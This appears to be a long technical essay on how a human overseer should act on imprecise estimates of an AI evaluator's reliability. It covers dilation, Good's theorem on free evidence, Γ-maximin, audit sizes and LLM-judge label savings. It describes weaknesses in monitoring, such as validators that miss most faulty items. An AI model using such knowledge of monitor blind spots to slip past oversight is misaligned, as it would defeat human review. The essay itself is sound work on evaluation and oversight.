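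Dempster's answers assume that, when A has parole, the guard always names B and also always names C, which is impossible. The bounds from the generalised Bayes rule also come from incompatible assumptions, since the δ that gives A the best chance after one name gives A the worst chance after the other. Gong and Meng compare this to overfitting, in which a statistical model adapts too closely to its data. But the generalised Bayes rule never leads to sure loss, and they report that its dilated answer is the most widely accepted solution.

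Changing the updating rule wouldn't help the overseer in the two evaluator examples. The share of each task type and the rate at which the signal fires are exact, so the highest and lowest P(H) are equal. Dempster's rule and the geometric rule were designed for a narrower class of models, but when those two values are equal, their formulas give the same bounds as the generalised Bayes rule.

Gong and Meng think how much dilation matters depends on what the bounds mean. If they are limits on the prices at which someone would bet, wider bounds only lead that person to decline more bets. If they are an estimate of a true value, such as the accuracy on bug fixes, widening them is counterproductive. In the task-type example, however, the overseer's knowledge of that accuracy hasn't become less precise. The audit had put it in [0.94, 1] before the overseer saw the task type, while the exact 0.97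 applied to a passed output of unknown type. The overseer still has to act on the wider interval, and loses something by holding back a sound output, unlike a gambler who declines a bet.

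## When free information makes the decision worse

An overseer who uses Γ-maximin releases outputs the evaluator has passed when their task type is unknown, but escalates them once the type is known, whichever type it is. The overseer can work out beforehand that learning the type, even for free, will lower the expected payoff, and so has a reason to pay not to be told. Most people would call that irrational, and it can't happen to someone who has a single probability distribution and follows the standard rules.

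### Why looking first usually pays

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Evidence is free if looking at it leaves the options and their payoffs unchanged.

Bradley and Steele (2016) explain the proof with a table of expected payoffs in *Can free evidence be bad?*, and the overseer's problem fits the same kind of table. Suppose the overseer knows that 94 per cent of passed bug fixes are sound, that all passed new features are sound, and that the two types are equally common.

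| Response | Bug fix | New feature | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Escalate | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best for each type | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Without the type, the overseer has to choose one response for both columns, and the best average is 0.70. Knowing the type lets the overseer escalate the bug fixes and release the new features, which raises the average to 0.77, a gain of 0.07 per output.

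For the general case, let f(a, E) be the probability of result E times the expected payoff of response a after E. Good's theorem is then

Σ_E max_a f(a, E) ≥ max_a Σ_E f(a, E)

The left side is the value of deciding after looking, and the right side is the value of deciding without looking. The inequality holds because, after each result, the best response is at least as good as the one that is best without looking, and adding up over the results gives the two sides. They are equal if the same response stays best after every result, in which case the evidence neither helps nor harms the decision.

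The theorem is about the payoff an overseer expects before looking. If the overseer then learns that the output is a bug fix, the expected payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.54, but looking was still the better choice.

The requirement that evidence be free also excludes some evidence that costs no money. In Bradley and Steele's example, someone is deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express*, and a friend offers to name the murderer first. This information isn't free in Good's sense, because it would spoil the book. Likewise, a warning isn't free to an overseer if having it on file would make a later failure harder to defend.

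Even with exact probabilities, free information can make a decision worse if people can't tell exactly what they have learned. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye describes a clock with one hand and four positions, based on an example by Timothy Williamson. A glance from a distance shows only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two beside it. In a betting problem that Ye takes from Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow, someone can bet that the position is even or that it is odd, and either bet wins 40 cents or loses 60. Before looking, neither bet is worth taking. If the hand is at 1, a glance leaves 4, 1 and 2 open, so the person thinks the position is probably even, bets on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so a free look leads to a certain loss. Someone who knew that the glance had left exactly 4, 1 and 2 open could work out that the hand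 was at 1 and avoid the loss, but the example assumes that nobody can tell exactly which positions a glance has ruled out.

### What the task type costs

The audit gave the overseer less than the table assumes. It established only that the two accuracies average 0.97, so each could be anywhere in [0.94, 1]. Without the type, releasing is worth 10 × 0.97 − 9 = 0.70. Once told the type, a Γ-maximin overseer escalates either way. Because the two accuracies always add up to 1.94, escalating both types is worth

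½ × 1.94 − 0.4 = 0.57

Every distribution in the credal set gives exactly 0.70 for releasing everything and 0.57 for escalating everything, so these two figures are not worst cases. An overseer who foresees the later decision would therefore give up as much as 0.13 per output to keep the task type hidden. With 25 equally common types, an overseer using Γ-maximin would withhold every output after learning its type, and so lose the full 0.70.

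Bradley and Steele's main example has the same structure. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The chance of black is one half, so the bet has an expected gain of 1. A person who first learns which urn the coin selected has no idea what the chance of black is, so the expected gain dilates to [−1, 3]. Under Γ-maximin they then decline the bet and get 0. If they foresee this, they would pay up to 1 not to learn which urn was selected.

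Ye credits Peter Wakker (1988) with tracing this problem, which many alternatives to expected utility share, to violations of the independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened. Under Γ-maximin, an overseer who knows that an output is a bug fix prefers escalating it to releasing it. But when the overseer compares whole policies before seeing the type, releasing everything is worth 0.70, while escalating bug fixes and releasing new features could be worth as little as 0.50, so the overseer prefers to release everything. This violates the independence axiom: both policies release new features, so the overseer should rank them by how they handle bug fixes and prefer the one that escalates them.

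If the credal set is a committee, each member has a single distribution. Bradley and Steele argue that Good's theorem then gives a member reason to look only if that member also makes the later decision. They compare this to Odysseus, who would rather sail past the sirens untied and stay aboard, but has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will jump once he hears them. Similarly, every committee member knows that the committee will escalate after learning the type, and expects to lose 0.13 as a result.

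### Rules that allow ignorance but never require it

Bradley and Steele ask whether a more permissive rule does better. They use maximality, which they call the non-dominated-set rule. This rule allows the overseer either to release or to escalate after learning the type, so the overseer can't be sure beforehand which it will be. Bradley and Steele therefore give learning the type a set of values under each distribution, one for each combination of later choices that the rule allows. If 94 per cent of bug fixes and all new features are sound, the four combinations of releasing and escalating are worth 0.50, 0.57, 0.70 and 0.77, while deciding without the type is worth 0.70. Neither learning the type nor deciding without it is always better, so the rule allows both.

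Bradley and Steele prove that this rule allows looking in every decision problem. Take any distribution in the credal set. After each possible result, the option that is best under that distribution can't be beaten under every distribution, so the rule still allows it. One possible value of looking is therefore the expected value, under that distribution, of always choosing its best option. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of not looking. The same holds for E-admissibility. They conclude that imprecise probabilities are defensible if we weaken the principle about free evidence to say that rationality may sometimes allow people to pay to avoid it, but should never require them to.

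Bradley and Steele also argue that no plausible rule does better. A rule that ranks every option but breaks the independence axiom can require people to pay to stay ignorant, whereas one that leaves some options unranked only allows it. They report that Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld reached similar findings in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), using a problem much like the urn problem. Bradley and Steele add a general proof and an account of how to reason backwards from later choices that nobody can predict.

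The result is less reassuring for an overseer than it sounds. Maximality allows the overseer to give up as much as 0.20 to avoid learning the type, because the later choices could turn out to be the worst combination. More importantly, the proof assumes that nobody knows how the later tie will be broken, but an organisation with an agreed tie-breaking policy does know. If that policy sends ties to a human reviewer, learning the type leads to escalation and the loss is again exactly 0.13, whereas nothing is lost if the policy is to release. Bradley and Steele acknowledge this for the committee, whose members would all prefer not to look if they knew that it settled disagreements by Γ-maximin.

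### When to ignore an observation

The overseer could instead read the type and ignore it. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014; first published in 2004) defends this in some cases. In one example, a doctor choosing a treatment for either flu or tuberculosis learns which neighbourhood the patient lives in. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor doesn't know which. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern show that this policy has the best worst case of any policy.

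In the task-type example, releasing everything earns 0.70 under every distribution in the credal set. One of those distributions has an accuracy of 0.97 for both types. The type then carries no information, so no policy can earn more than 0.70 under that distribution. No policy, even a randomised one, can therefore guarantee more than 0.70. Ignoring the type also has the advantage that Grünwald and Halpern call reliability, meaning that the overseer earns the 0.70 it expects on average, whatever the true accuracies are.

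The argument requires that the payoffs don't depend on the observation. If an unsound bug fix lost 20 instead of 9, and accuracy were 0.97 for both types, the best response would be to escalate bug fixes and release new features. The argument also may not hold if the overseer has evidence that partly determines how the observation and the outcome are related. Ignoring the observation may or may not have the best worst case then.

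The problem is more serious with the unvalidated warning signal. Its credal set also includes a distribution in which the signal is pure noise, so releasing everything again has the best worst case, at 0.70. Escalating the 4 per cent of passed outputs on which the signal fires yields 0.684 if all of those outputs are sound and 0.954 if three in four are defective. By ignoring the signal, the overseer avoids a possible loss of 0.016 but gives up a possible gain of 0.254.

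Grünwald and Halpern suggest that regret may sometimes be a better standard than the worst payoff, and regret separates the two cases well. For the task types, the largest regret is 0.07 for releasing everything, 0.20 for escalating everything and 0.27 for escalating only one type. For the signal, it is 0.26 for releasing everything and 0.016 for escalating after a warning. An overseer who minimizes the largest regret therefore ignores the task type but escalates after a warning. Applying the same test after seeing the type or signal leads to the same decisions, so this overseer has no reason to avoid the information. This isn't a general theorem, and regret has drawbacks, such as depending on which other options are available.

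A few labelled cases don't always help either. Grünwald and Halpern describe a prediction problem where the observation is irrelevant and one kind of error carries 1.4 times the loss of the other. Someone who starts from a uniform prior and learns from four past cases has an expected loss about 14 per cent higher than someone who ignores the observation, because chance patterns in the four cases mislead them. But if the observation fully determines the outcome, the person who learns from the four cases predicts correctly, while the person who ignores the observation is wrong half the time.

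### Committing to a policy beforehand

An overseer who plans to ignore the type has to follow that plan even after seeing the type. Under Ye's principle about the value of evidence, more evidence is always at least as good as less, provided the person is certain to follow the plan that was best in advance.

The reason is that evidence adds policies without removing any. An overseer with three possible responses and no information about type has three policies. An overseer who knows the type has nine, since each response to bug fixes can be paired with each response to new features. These nine include the original three, which give both types the same response, so the best of the nine can't be worse than the best of the three. Ye extends the argument to comparisons between two sources of evidence. For example, a more reliable weather forecast lets people come closer to carrying an umbrella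 exactly when it rains.

Commitment works in the task-type example. If the overseer commits to releasing all passed outputs, the value stays at 0.70 whether or not anyone reads the task type. As with the coin toss, software can apply the policy before anyone can reconsider.

The commitment depends on the mix of tasks staying the same as in the audit. If bug fixes really are only 94 per cent sound and start to make up more than about 74 per cent of passed outputs, overall accuracy drops below 0.956 and the overseer should escalate. A developer who knew the policy could also send mostly the weaker type. The overseer should therefore keep recording task types, even if the policy doesn't use them to decide individual cases, and should review the policy when the mix changes.

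Committing to a plan avoids the loss caused by changing course, but it also preserves any fault in the rule that selected the plan. An overseer who compares policies by their worst payoff and then commits will permanently ignore the warning signal.

### Enlarging the credal set

The overseer can also make its early and late decisions agree by allowing every combination of the two accuracies, including 0.94 for both and 1 for both, instead of only the pairs that average 0.97. Economists call such a credal set rectangular. The interval for an output of unknown type then becomes [0.94, 1], the same as after learning the type, so the overseer escalates from the start and has no reason to avoid learning the type.

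Enlarging the credal set gives this consistency but discards the one thing that the very large audit established. By the audit's figures, the overseer now loses 0.13 on every output, whether or not anyone reads the task type. With 25 task types, the overseer would withhold every output from the start. The enlargement also works only for the observation it was built for, so the credal set may need enlarging again if the overseer later sorts outputs by programming language.

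The wider interval is right in one situation, when the overseer has no idea what mix of tasks is coming. The accuracy for an output of unknown type could then be anything from 0.94 to 1, and the overseer escalates everything because of actual ignorance, not just to stay consistent.

### Changing the updating rule

The overseer can also keep the original credal set and change how an observation updates it, as in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed in AI alignment research. The generalised Bayes rule discards everything that a distribution implied about results that did not occur. The infra-Bayesian update records this in a constant attached to each distribution, equal to the payoff that the overseer's plan would have earned under that distribution if the observation had come out differently.

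Suppose the output is a bug fix and the plan for new features is to release them. Under a distribution in which only 94 per cent of bug fixes are sound, every new feature is sound, so a high constant offsets the low payoff for releasing the bug fix. The total for releasing is 0.70 under every distribution. The total for escalating the bug fix can be as low as 0.50, if all bug fixes are sound and the defects are among the new features, so the overseer releases the bug fix as planned.

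The result depends on the plan for the type that didn't turn up. The table gives the worst-case total for each combination.

| Plan for new features | Release the bug fix | Escalate the bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Escalate | 0.50 | 0.57 |

An overseer who plans to escalate new features does better by escalating the bug fix too, so both "release everything" and "escalate everything" are stable under this update. The overseer can tell that 0.70 is better than 0.57 only by comparing whole policies in advance. The update gives an agent a reason to carry out a good plan after the observation, so the agent doesn't need willpower or a binding mechanism. But someone still has to find the plan, and the agent has to keep track of events that did not happen, which becomes harder as observations accumulate.

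### Trusting a better-informed self

Some philosophers accept that people with imprecise probabilities may pay to avoid evidence, but look for another sense in which such people value it. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) proposes that people value evidence if they defer to their later selves, who have seen it, as they would to an expert.

Because of dilation, deference cannot simply mean that the overseer's present interval for an output matches the interval they know they will have later. The overseer knows that the later interval will be [0.94, 1] for either type, so the present interval would also have to be [0.94, 1], but the audit puts the present value at exactly 0.97. Molinari's stronger principle requires only that if the later self would find a bet favourable under every distribution in the updated set, the present self finds it favourable on learning that fact. He proves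 that anyone who updates every distribution by Bayes' rule defers to their later self in this sense.

Molinari also restates the principle as a choice between a default option and a sealed box. The box contains the alternative if the later self prefers it under every distribution, and otherwise contains the default. Deference means preferring the box to the default whenever the later self might have such a preference. If the overseer's default is to escalate and the evidence is the warning signal, the box contains "release" when the signal is silent, because q then lies in [0.969, 1] and releasing is better across that whole range. After a warning, neither option is better across the whole range of q, so the box contains "escalate". Choosing the box means releasing silent cases and escalating the rest, which earns at least 0.684, compared with 0.57 for escalating everything.

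With the task types, the later self has no such preference, because releasing is better at one end of [0.94, 1] and escalating is better at the other. The box always contains the default, so if the default is to release, the overseer keeps the 0.70. But a Γ-maximin overseer escalates after learning the type even though escalating isn't better under every distribution. Molinari's principle doesn't cover that choice, so the overseer can satisfy the principle and still lose 0.13. Molinari notes that supporters of Γ-maximin may not accept his notion of a favourable bet. His restatement also covers only choices between two options.

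Ye mentions that the philosopher Nilanjan Das keeps the original principle about free evidence but restricts it to people who follow a particular decision rule. On Das's approach, an inquiry goes wrong when people expect to revise their beliefs in a way that their present beliefs don't endorse, and norms for deciding over time can then protect the value of evidence. Such a norm has to stop the overseer from later acting on [0.94, 1] as though the average of 0.97 had never been established. Here, it would have the same effect as commitment.

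### Why the sign depends on the definition

Whether free information can have a negative value depends partly on how we define its value. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* distinguishes two measures. The first, the rule-specific value, is how much the information improves the decision by the standard of a chosen rule. Under Γ-maximin, it is the highest lower expectation among policies that may use the information, minus the highest lower expectation among single responses. The second is the range of ordinary values of information across the distributions in the credal set.

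The paper proves that the rule-specific value under Γ-maximin is never negative if the available policies include those that ignore the information. In its example, the value is negative because those policies are excluded, so the decision maker has to respond differently to different results. The paper calls this loss a static counterpart of Bradley and Steele's finding, but the two losses arise in different ways, as the task types show.

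| How the overseer values the task type | Value per output |
|---|---|
| Compares all policies in advance by their worst case | 0 |
| Compares only policies that treat the two types differently | −0.20 |
| Decides again by Γ-maximin after learning the type | −0.13 |
| Calculates an ordinary value for each distribution | 0 to 0.07 |

An overseer who decides again after learning the type loses 0.13 by abandoning a plan that was better by their own standard. They were not forced to act on the type, since they respond the same way to both types. An overseer who compares whole policies in advance, and is free to ignore the type, never assigns a negative value to learning it.

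The rule-specific value can also exceed every ordinary value. In the earlier choice between following a verdict, reversing it and paying a human, with q in [0.3, 0.9], knowing for certain which answer was better would guarantee a payoff of 1. Γ-maximin guarantees 0.45 without that knowledge, so the knowledge is worth 0.55. For any single q, the best response earns between 0.5 and 0.9, so the ordinary value is between 0.1 and 0.5. If the overseer could toss a coin, the guarantee without the knowledge would rise to 0.5 and the knowledge would be worth 0.5, the top of the ordinary range. In the paper's own example, the excess also disappears once randomised choices are allowed.

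Its main application is a model of two ways to manage the side effects of chemotherapy, in which twelve combinations of evidence are all defensible. Perfect information is worth about £329 per patient under the combination chosen as a reference, and between £84 and £514 over the whole credal set. An analyst who checked only the twelve combinations would find a maximum of £349, because the highest value comes from a mixture of two of them. The rule-specific value under Γ-maximin is about £189. If research were worthwhile only above £250 per patient, it would be justified under the reference combination but not under Γ-maximin. The range over the credal set includes £250, so the answer would depend on which evidence the analyst trusts.

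## How many labelled checks would change the decision

A labelled check can improve a decision only if some possible result would change the response. After the original audit, which found 46 sound outputs in 50, no single further check would change it. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, a Γ-maximin overseer who is escalating could switch to releasing after 83 more checks at the earliest, if every output proved sound, or to withholding after 63 at the earliest, if every output proved defective. A batch of 60 checks would therefore cost 24 and leave the response unchanged whatever it found. The overseer has to value checks in batches large enough to move the bounds across a threshold.

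### From escalation to release

Γ-maximin releases once the lower bound on q reaches 1 − k/L, which is 0.956 with the usual payoffs. Suppose the overseer starts a fresh record for an evaluator and every checked output proves sound. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower limit after n such checks is 0.025^(1/n), so release requires

n ≥ ln 0.025 / ln(1 − k/L)

This comes to 81.1, so the overseer needs 82 checks. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5 per cent risk at the lower end, so 0.05 replaces 0.025 and the number falls to 66. Γ-maximin does not use the upper bound here, so a one-sided bound is reasonable if the overseer chooses it before seeing any results.

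With d defects among the n checks, the imprecise Dirichlet model requires

n ≥ dL/k + s(L − k)/k

For a clean record and s = 2 this is 43, where the lower bound is 43/45 and releasing and escalating are equally good. Each defect adds L/k checks, which is 22.5 here. Clopper–Pearson has no such simple formula once the record contains a defect, so the overseer has to find the smallest n at which an evaluator with a defect rate of k/L would produce d or fewer defects at most 2.5 per cent of the time.

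| Defects allowed | Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | Clopper–Pearson, one-sided | Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 2 | Chance that an evaluator with q = 0.99 passes the two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 66 | 43 | 44% |
| 1 | 124 | 105 | 66 | 65% |
| 2 | 160 | 140 | 88 | 78% |

Relying on fewer checks increases the risk of releasing too early. Escalating is the better response when an evaluator's q is 0.94, but such an evaluator would still produce 43 clean checks in a row about 7 per cent of the time, and 82 in a row about 0.6 per cent.

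The last column shows the opposite risk, that a good evaluator fails. An evaluator with a q of 0.99 fails the 82-check test more than half of the time because at least one defect turns up. Allowing for a defect or two lets good evaluators pass more often, but the overseer has to decide on the allowance in advance. Someone who plans 82 checks, finds one defect and then extends the audit to 124 gives the evaluator two chances to pass. An evaluator whose true q is exactly at the threshold then passes 3.8 per cent of the time, above the intended limit of 2.5 per cent.

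Whether the checks are worth their cost depends on how many outputs will follow. If q is 0.99, releasing earns 0.90 per output and escalating earns 0.59. Eighty-two checks at 0.4 each cost 32.8, so an audit that passes recovers its cost after about 106 outputs. But 56 per cent of audits fail, so auditing breaks even on average only if at least about 241 outputs follow. With 1,000 outputs to come, the average net gain is 103 if the test allows no defects, 151 if it allows one and 179 if it allows two.

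The stakes affect the number of checks needed more than the choice of interval does. The two-sided test needs slightly fewer than 3.7 × L/k clean checks, so it needs 17 if an unsound release loses 2 and 912 if it loses 99. Auditors' mistakes raise these numbers. If auditors never raise a false alarm but catch only 47 per cent of defects, as in the earlier example, the overseer needs 175 clean checks instead of 82.

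### What checks do under the other rules

A clean record changes the responses at different points under each rule. The table uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval.

| Clean checks so far | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Withhold | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| 5 to 81 | Escalate | Release or escalate | Release or escalate |
| 82 to 90 | Release | Release | Release or escalate |
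| 91 or more | Release | Release | Release |

Under E-admissibility, release is admissible before any checks. Five clean checks rule out withholding, and 82 rule out escalation. Under interval dominance, it takes nine more to rule out escalation because the rule compares the best case for escalating with the worst case for releasing.

The value of a check under E-admissibility therefore depends on how the overseer breaks ties. If ties go to a human, release requires 82 clean checks, as under Γ-maximin. If the default is to release, checks change the decision only when they find enough defects to rule release out. In an audit of 50 outputs, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit falls below 0.956 only if at least six are defective. When an evaluator's q is 0.90, releasing earns nothing and escalating would earn 0.50, but the audit finds six or more defects only about 38 per cent of the time.

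A response that the evidence has ruled out can also become possible again. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model, a defect on the first check gives an upper bound of 2/3, which rules out release, but 20 sound outputs in a row would raise the bound above 0.956 again. This can happen because the interval after more checks need not lie inside the earlier one.

### Bounds that never narrow

All these numbers assume that the bounds narrow as labels come in. With some credal sets they don't, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Hibshman and Weninger illustrate it with an urn of 100 red, blue and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The credal set contains one distribution for each possible mix, and under each the draws are independent. Drawing a red ball rules out the mixes that contain no red, which moves the bounds on the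 probability that the next ball is red from [0, 1] to [0.01, 1]. Drawing more red balls doesn't change these bounds.

An overseer has the same problem if the committee has one member for each value of q from 0 to 1, each certain of that value. A sound output eliminates only the member who thought sound outputs were impossible. Less dogmatic members also cause the problem if there is no limit on how strongly they hold their opinions. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, release takes 21.5 clean checks for each unit of s, which is 43 checks at s = 2, 215 at s = 10 and 2,150 at s = 100. If the credal set allows every value of s, no number of checks is enough.

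Hibshman and Weninger describe several responses to inertia. Walley doesn't regard it as a real problem, because he sees it as the consequence of starting from complete imprecision. His imprecise Dirichlet model shows that someone can start from bounds of 0 and 1 and still learn, provided they fix s in advance. Susanna Rinard argues that a completely imprecise credal set doesn't represent a valid state of mind, so the sets that cause inertia should not occur. Aron Vallinder thinks the problem is widespread under some interpretations of imprecise probability.

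Hibshman and Weninger consider inertia a defect of the standard model. They propose that people give more confidence to the distributions in the set that predicted the observations well. They conjecture that if people also form confidences about those confidences, and so on, nearly all of them approach a uniform distribution over the original set. In the urn example, the probability of red would then rise from 1/3 to about 0.51 after one red ball and to about 0.61 after two. Finite simulations support the conjecture, but there is no proof. If it holds, most of the imprecision would also disappear. An overseer with a uniform distribution over q would release after 21 clean checks, about a quarter of the number that the Clopper–Pearson test requires.

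Clopper–Pearson avoids inertia differently, by discarding every value of q that would make the record too improbable. Bayes' rule discards a member only when an observation had probability zero under that member.

The stubborn committee members can also stop a Γ-maximin overseer from paying for checks at all. With the audit interval, [0.808, 0.978], one member is certain that q is 0.808 and thinks escalating is best whatever the checks find. By that member's estimate, a plan that buys checks and responds to their results can't earn more than the 0.41 from escalating. The plan's lower expectation is therefore at most 0.41, which the overseer can guarantee without checks. By the rule-specific measure in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, any number of checks is worth zero before subtracting their cost, and so is learning q exactly.

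By the ordinary value of information, learning q is worth nothing to anyone already certain of it, but about 0.17 per output to someone who gives a probability of 0.87 to a q of 0.978 and 0.13 to a q of 0.808. If the evidence has already put q above 0.4 and more than about 155 outputs are to follow, running 82 checks also has a lower maximum regret than escalating every output. An overseer who decides about outputs by their worst case therefore needs a different standard for deciding about checks.

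### Only escalation produces labels

The overseer often doesn't have to collect labels separately, because a perfect reviewer finds out whether each escalated output is sound, and that result adds a label to the record. Releasing or withholding an output adds no label, unless a released defect later becomes visible in use. How the overseer handles current outputs therefore determines whether the bounds can change later.

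A Γ-maximin overseer with no record withholds everything and so never learns, but five labelled checks can be enough to change its decision. If all five outputs are sound, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit rises to 0.478 and the overseer starts to escalate. Because the overseer can release outputs that prove sound, checking an output it would otherwise withhold has an average payoff of q − 0.4, which is positive for any evaluator whose verdicts are worth escalating.

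From then on, the labels accumulate. If the first 82 labelled outputs are all sound, the overseer switches to releasing and stops collecting labels. Suppose a new version of the model under review then lowers q to 0.90. Releasing now earns nothing and escalating would earn 0.50, but the overseer's record is still 82 sound outputs out of 82. An overseer can therefore remain too cautious or too confident, because neither withholding nor releasing produces the labels that would correct it.

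Sending ties to a human avoids part of the problem, because the overseer keeps getting labels for as long as the evidence does not rule out escalation. An overseer who breaks ties in favour of release gets no labels. Under any of the rules, the overseer can keep the record up to date by checking a random share of released outputs before use. Each check adds a loss of 0.4 and prevents an average loss of 9(1 − q), so at a q of 0.99 it adds a net loss of 0.31. Checking one released output in 20 adds a net loss of about 0.016 per output and yields 82 labels from every 1,640 outputs.

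The labelled outputs also have to be chosen with known probabilities. Suppose the overseer releases 900 of 1,000 passed outputs and escalates the 100 that look doubtful. Reviewers find 80 of the escalated outputs sound, and 49 sound in a random sample of 50 released outputs. In the combined record, 129 of 150 outputs are sound, or 86 per cent. But each released output in the sample represents 18 released outputs, so the better estimate for all 1,000 is (49 × 18 + 80)/1,000, or 96.2 per cent.

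*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) bases a study design on this kind of weighting. An AI judge rates every item, people rate a sample, and the investigator sets each item's chance of entering the sample. Because those chances are known, the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) likewise randomly selects which comparisons to send to a human, with a calculated probability for each. Weighting cannot help with a group of outputs that has no chance of being checked.

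### Which outputs to label

In the task-type example, a very large audit put q at exactly 0.97 but left each type's accuracy anywhere in [0.94, 1]. Another thousand checks on the pooled outputs would change neither interval. Labels on bug fixes alone can settle the response for either type:

- If 82 bug fixes are all sound, the overseer can release bug fixes.
- If at least five of the 82 are defective, the upper limit for bug fixes falls below 0.984. The two accuracies add up to 1.94, so new features must be above 0.956, and the overseer can release those without having labelled any.

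If all bug fixes are sound, the 82 checks find no defects. The overseer then releases bug fixes and escalates new features, which earns 0.77 per output. An overseer who had been escalating both types earned 0.57, so the gain makes up for the checks after 164 outputs. One who had committed to releasing both types earned 0.70 and would need about 469. If only 94 per cent of bug fixes are sound, the checks find five or more defects about 55 per cent of the time. If both types have an accuracy of 0.97, the checks will most likely leave the intervals too wide to release either type on its own.

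Far fewer labels are needed for the unvalidated warning signal, which fires on 4 per cent of passed outputs. If five outputs with a warning were checked and all were sound, that would again be enough for a Γ-maximin overseer to start escalating such outputs instead of withholding them. All five would be sound about 86 per cent of the time if the signal is pure noise, and about once in a thousand times if three in four warnings are correct. An overseer who sampled from all passed outputs would need about 125 checks to find five with a warning.

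Pooled checks are also a poor way to measure how well an evaluator catches defects, because most of the checked outputs are sound. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested AI validators on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be acceptable and the other not. The validators agreed with the majority of a group of human judges on 93.7 to 95.3 per cent of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five other people did. Yet they caught only 9 to 20 per cent of the faulty pairs, while a single human judge caught 47 per cent. Because only 5.5 per cent of the pairs were faulty, a validator could miss nearly all of them and still agree with people most of the time.

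At that rate, 100 random labels would include only five or six faulty pairs, far too few to give useful bounds on the detection rate. An overseer who needs those bounds should oversample the outputs most likely to be defective and weight the results to correct for this.

### How many labels a judge can save

AI judges cost little to run, so researchers have asked whether a large number of their verdicts can replace some of the human labels. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. It takes the judge's average score on a large set of outputs and adds the average human score minus the average judge score on a small labelled set. If a judge passes 87.5 per cent of all outputs, and on 100 labelled ones it passes 88 while people find 90 sound, the estimated share of sound outputs is 87.5 + 2, or 89.5 per cent.

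Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what such corrections can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers. If the labelled outputs are a uniform random sample and both scores are yes-or-no, no unbiased method can make n labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

however many verdicts the judge supplies. When the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. A better judge can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is a factor of four. In tests on exam questions and chatbot conversations, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies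 to any judge.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a saving either. The evaluator from the first section, with a detection rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, saves the fewest labels on systems that rarely fail. If 10 per cent of outputs are defective, ρ² is 0.46 and each label can replace nearly 1.9 labels used without the evaluator. If only 1 per cent are defective, the evaluator is right slightly more often, about 95 per cent of the time, but ρ² falls to 0.10 and each label can replace only 1.1.

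Kim turns the same relationship into a formula for planning a study. Suppose n* human labels would give the required precision without a judge, and the judge rates N items. The number of human labels needed is then

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N)

With n* = 200, ρ² = 0.7 and N = 2,000, the formula gives 65 labels. More judge ratings reduce this number further, but never below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. The value of ρ² has to come from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the main study will have too few labels.

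Sampling more heavily from the outputs on which the judge is unreliable saves a little more labelling. In Kim's calculations, this needed up to 12.9 per cent fewer human labels than sampling every group at the same rate, but barely 2 per cent fewer when the judge's reliability differed only moderately between groups. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports larger gains from concentrating labels where results are expected to vary most. The mean squared error of its estimates was up to 28 per cent lower than with uniform sampling, and the improvement was greatest when labels were few. *Metric Match* (2026) uses labels from several AI models to choose which texts people should annotate to estimate how closely a judge tracks human scores.

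Bounds on the judge's error rates can also make estimates of the failure rate more accurate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use a small labelled set to calculate 75% intervals for a judge's detection and false-alarm rates. They then find the failure rate that best fits both the human labels and the judge's other verdicts, while keeping both rates inside their intervals. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with standard methods. A version that sorted outputs by the judge's confidence and treated each group separately reduced it by up to about 30 per cent. Both methods gained most when labels were scarce.

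The method accepts some bias in exchange for a less variable estimate. Shen and colleagues show that fixing the error rates at wrong values causes a bias that more data does not remove. When 5 per cent of outputs fail, a mistake in the false-alarm rate biases the estimate about 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the detection rate. Intervals at the 75 per cent level also exclude the true rate fairly often. That may be acceptable for an estimate that should be close on average, but not for a lower bound used to decide when to release.

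*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that correction methods, including prediction-powered inference, became unstable with fewer than 200 expert annotations. It tested them on regression coefficients, which are harder to estimate than an average, so the figure may not apply here. But Kim's formula relies on a large-sample approximation, so a plan that calls for 65 labels should include some extra.

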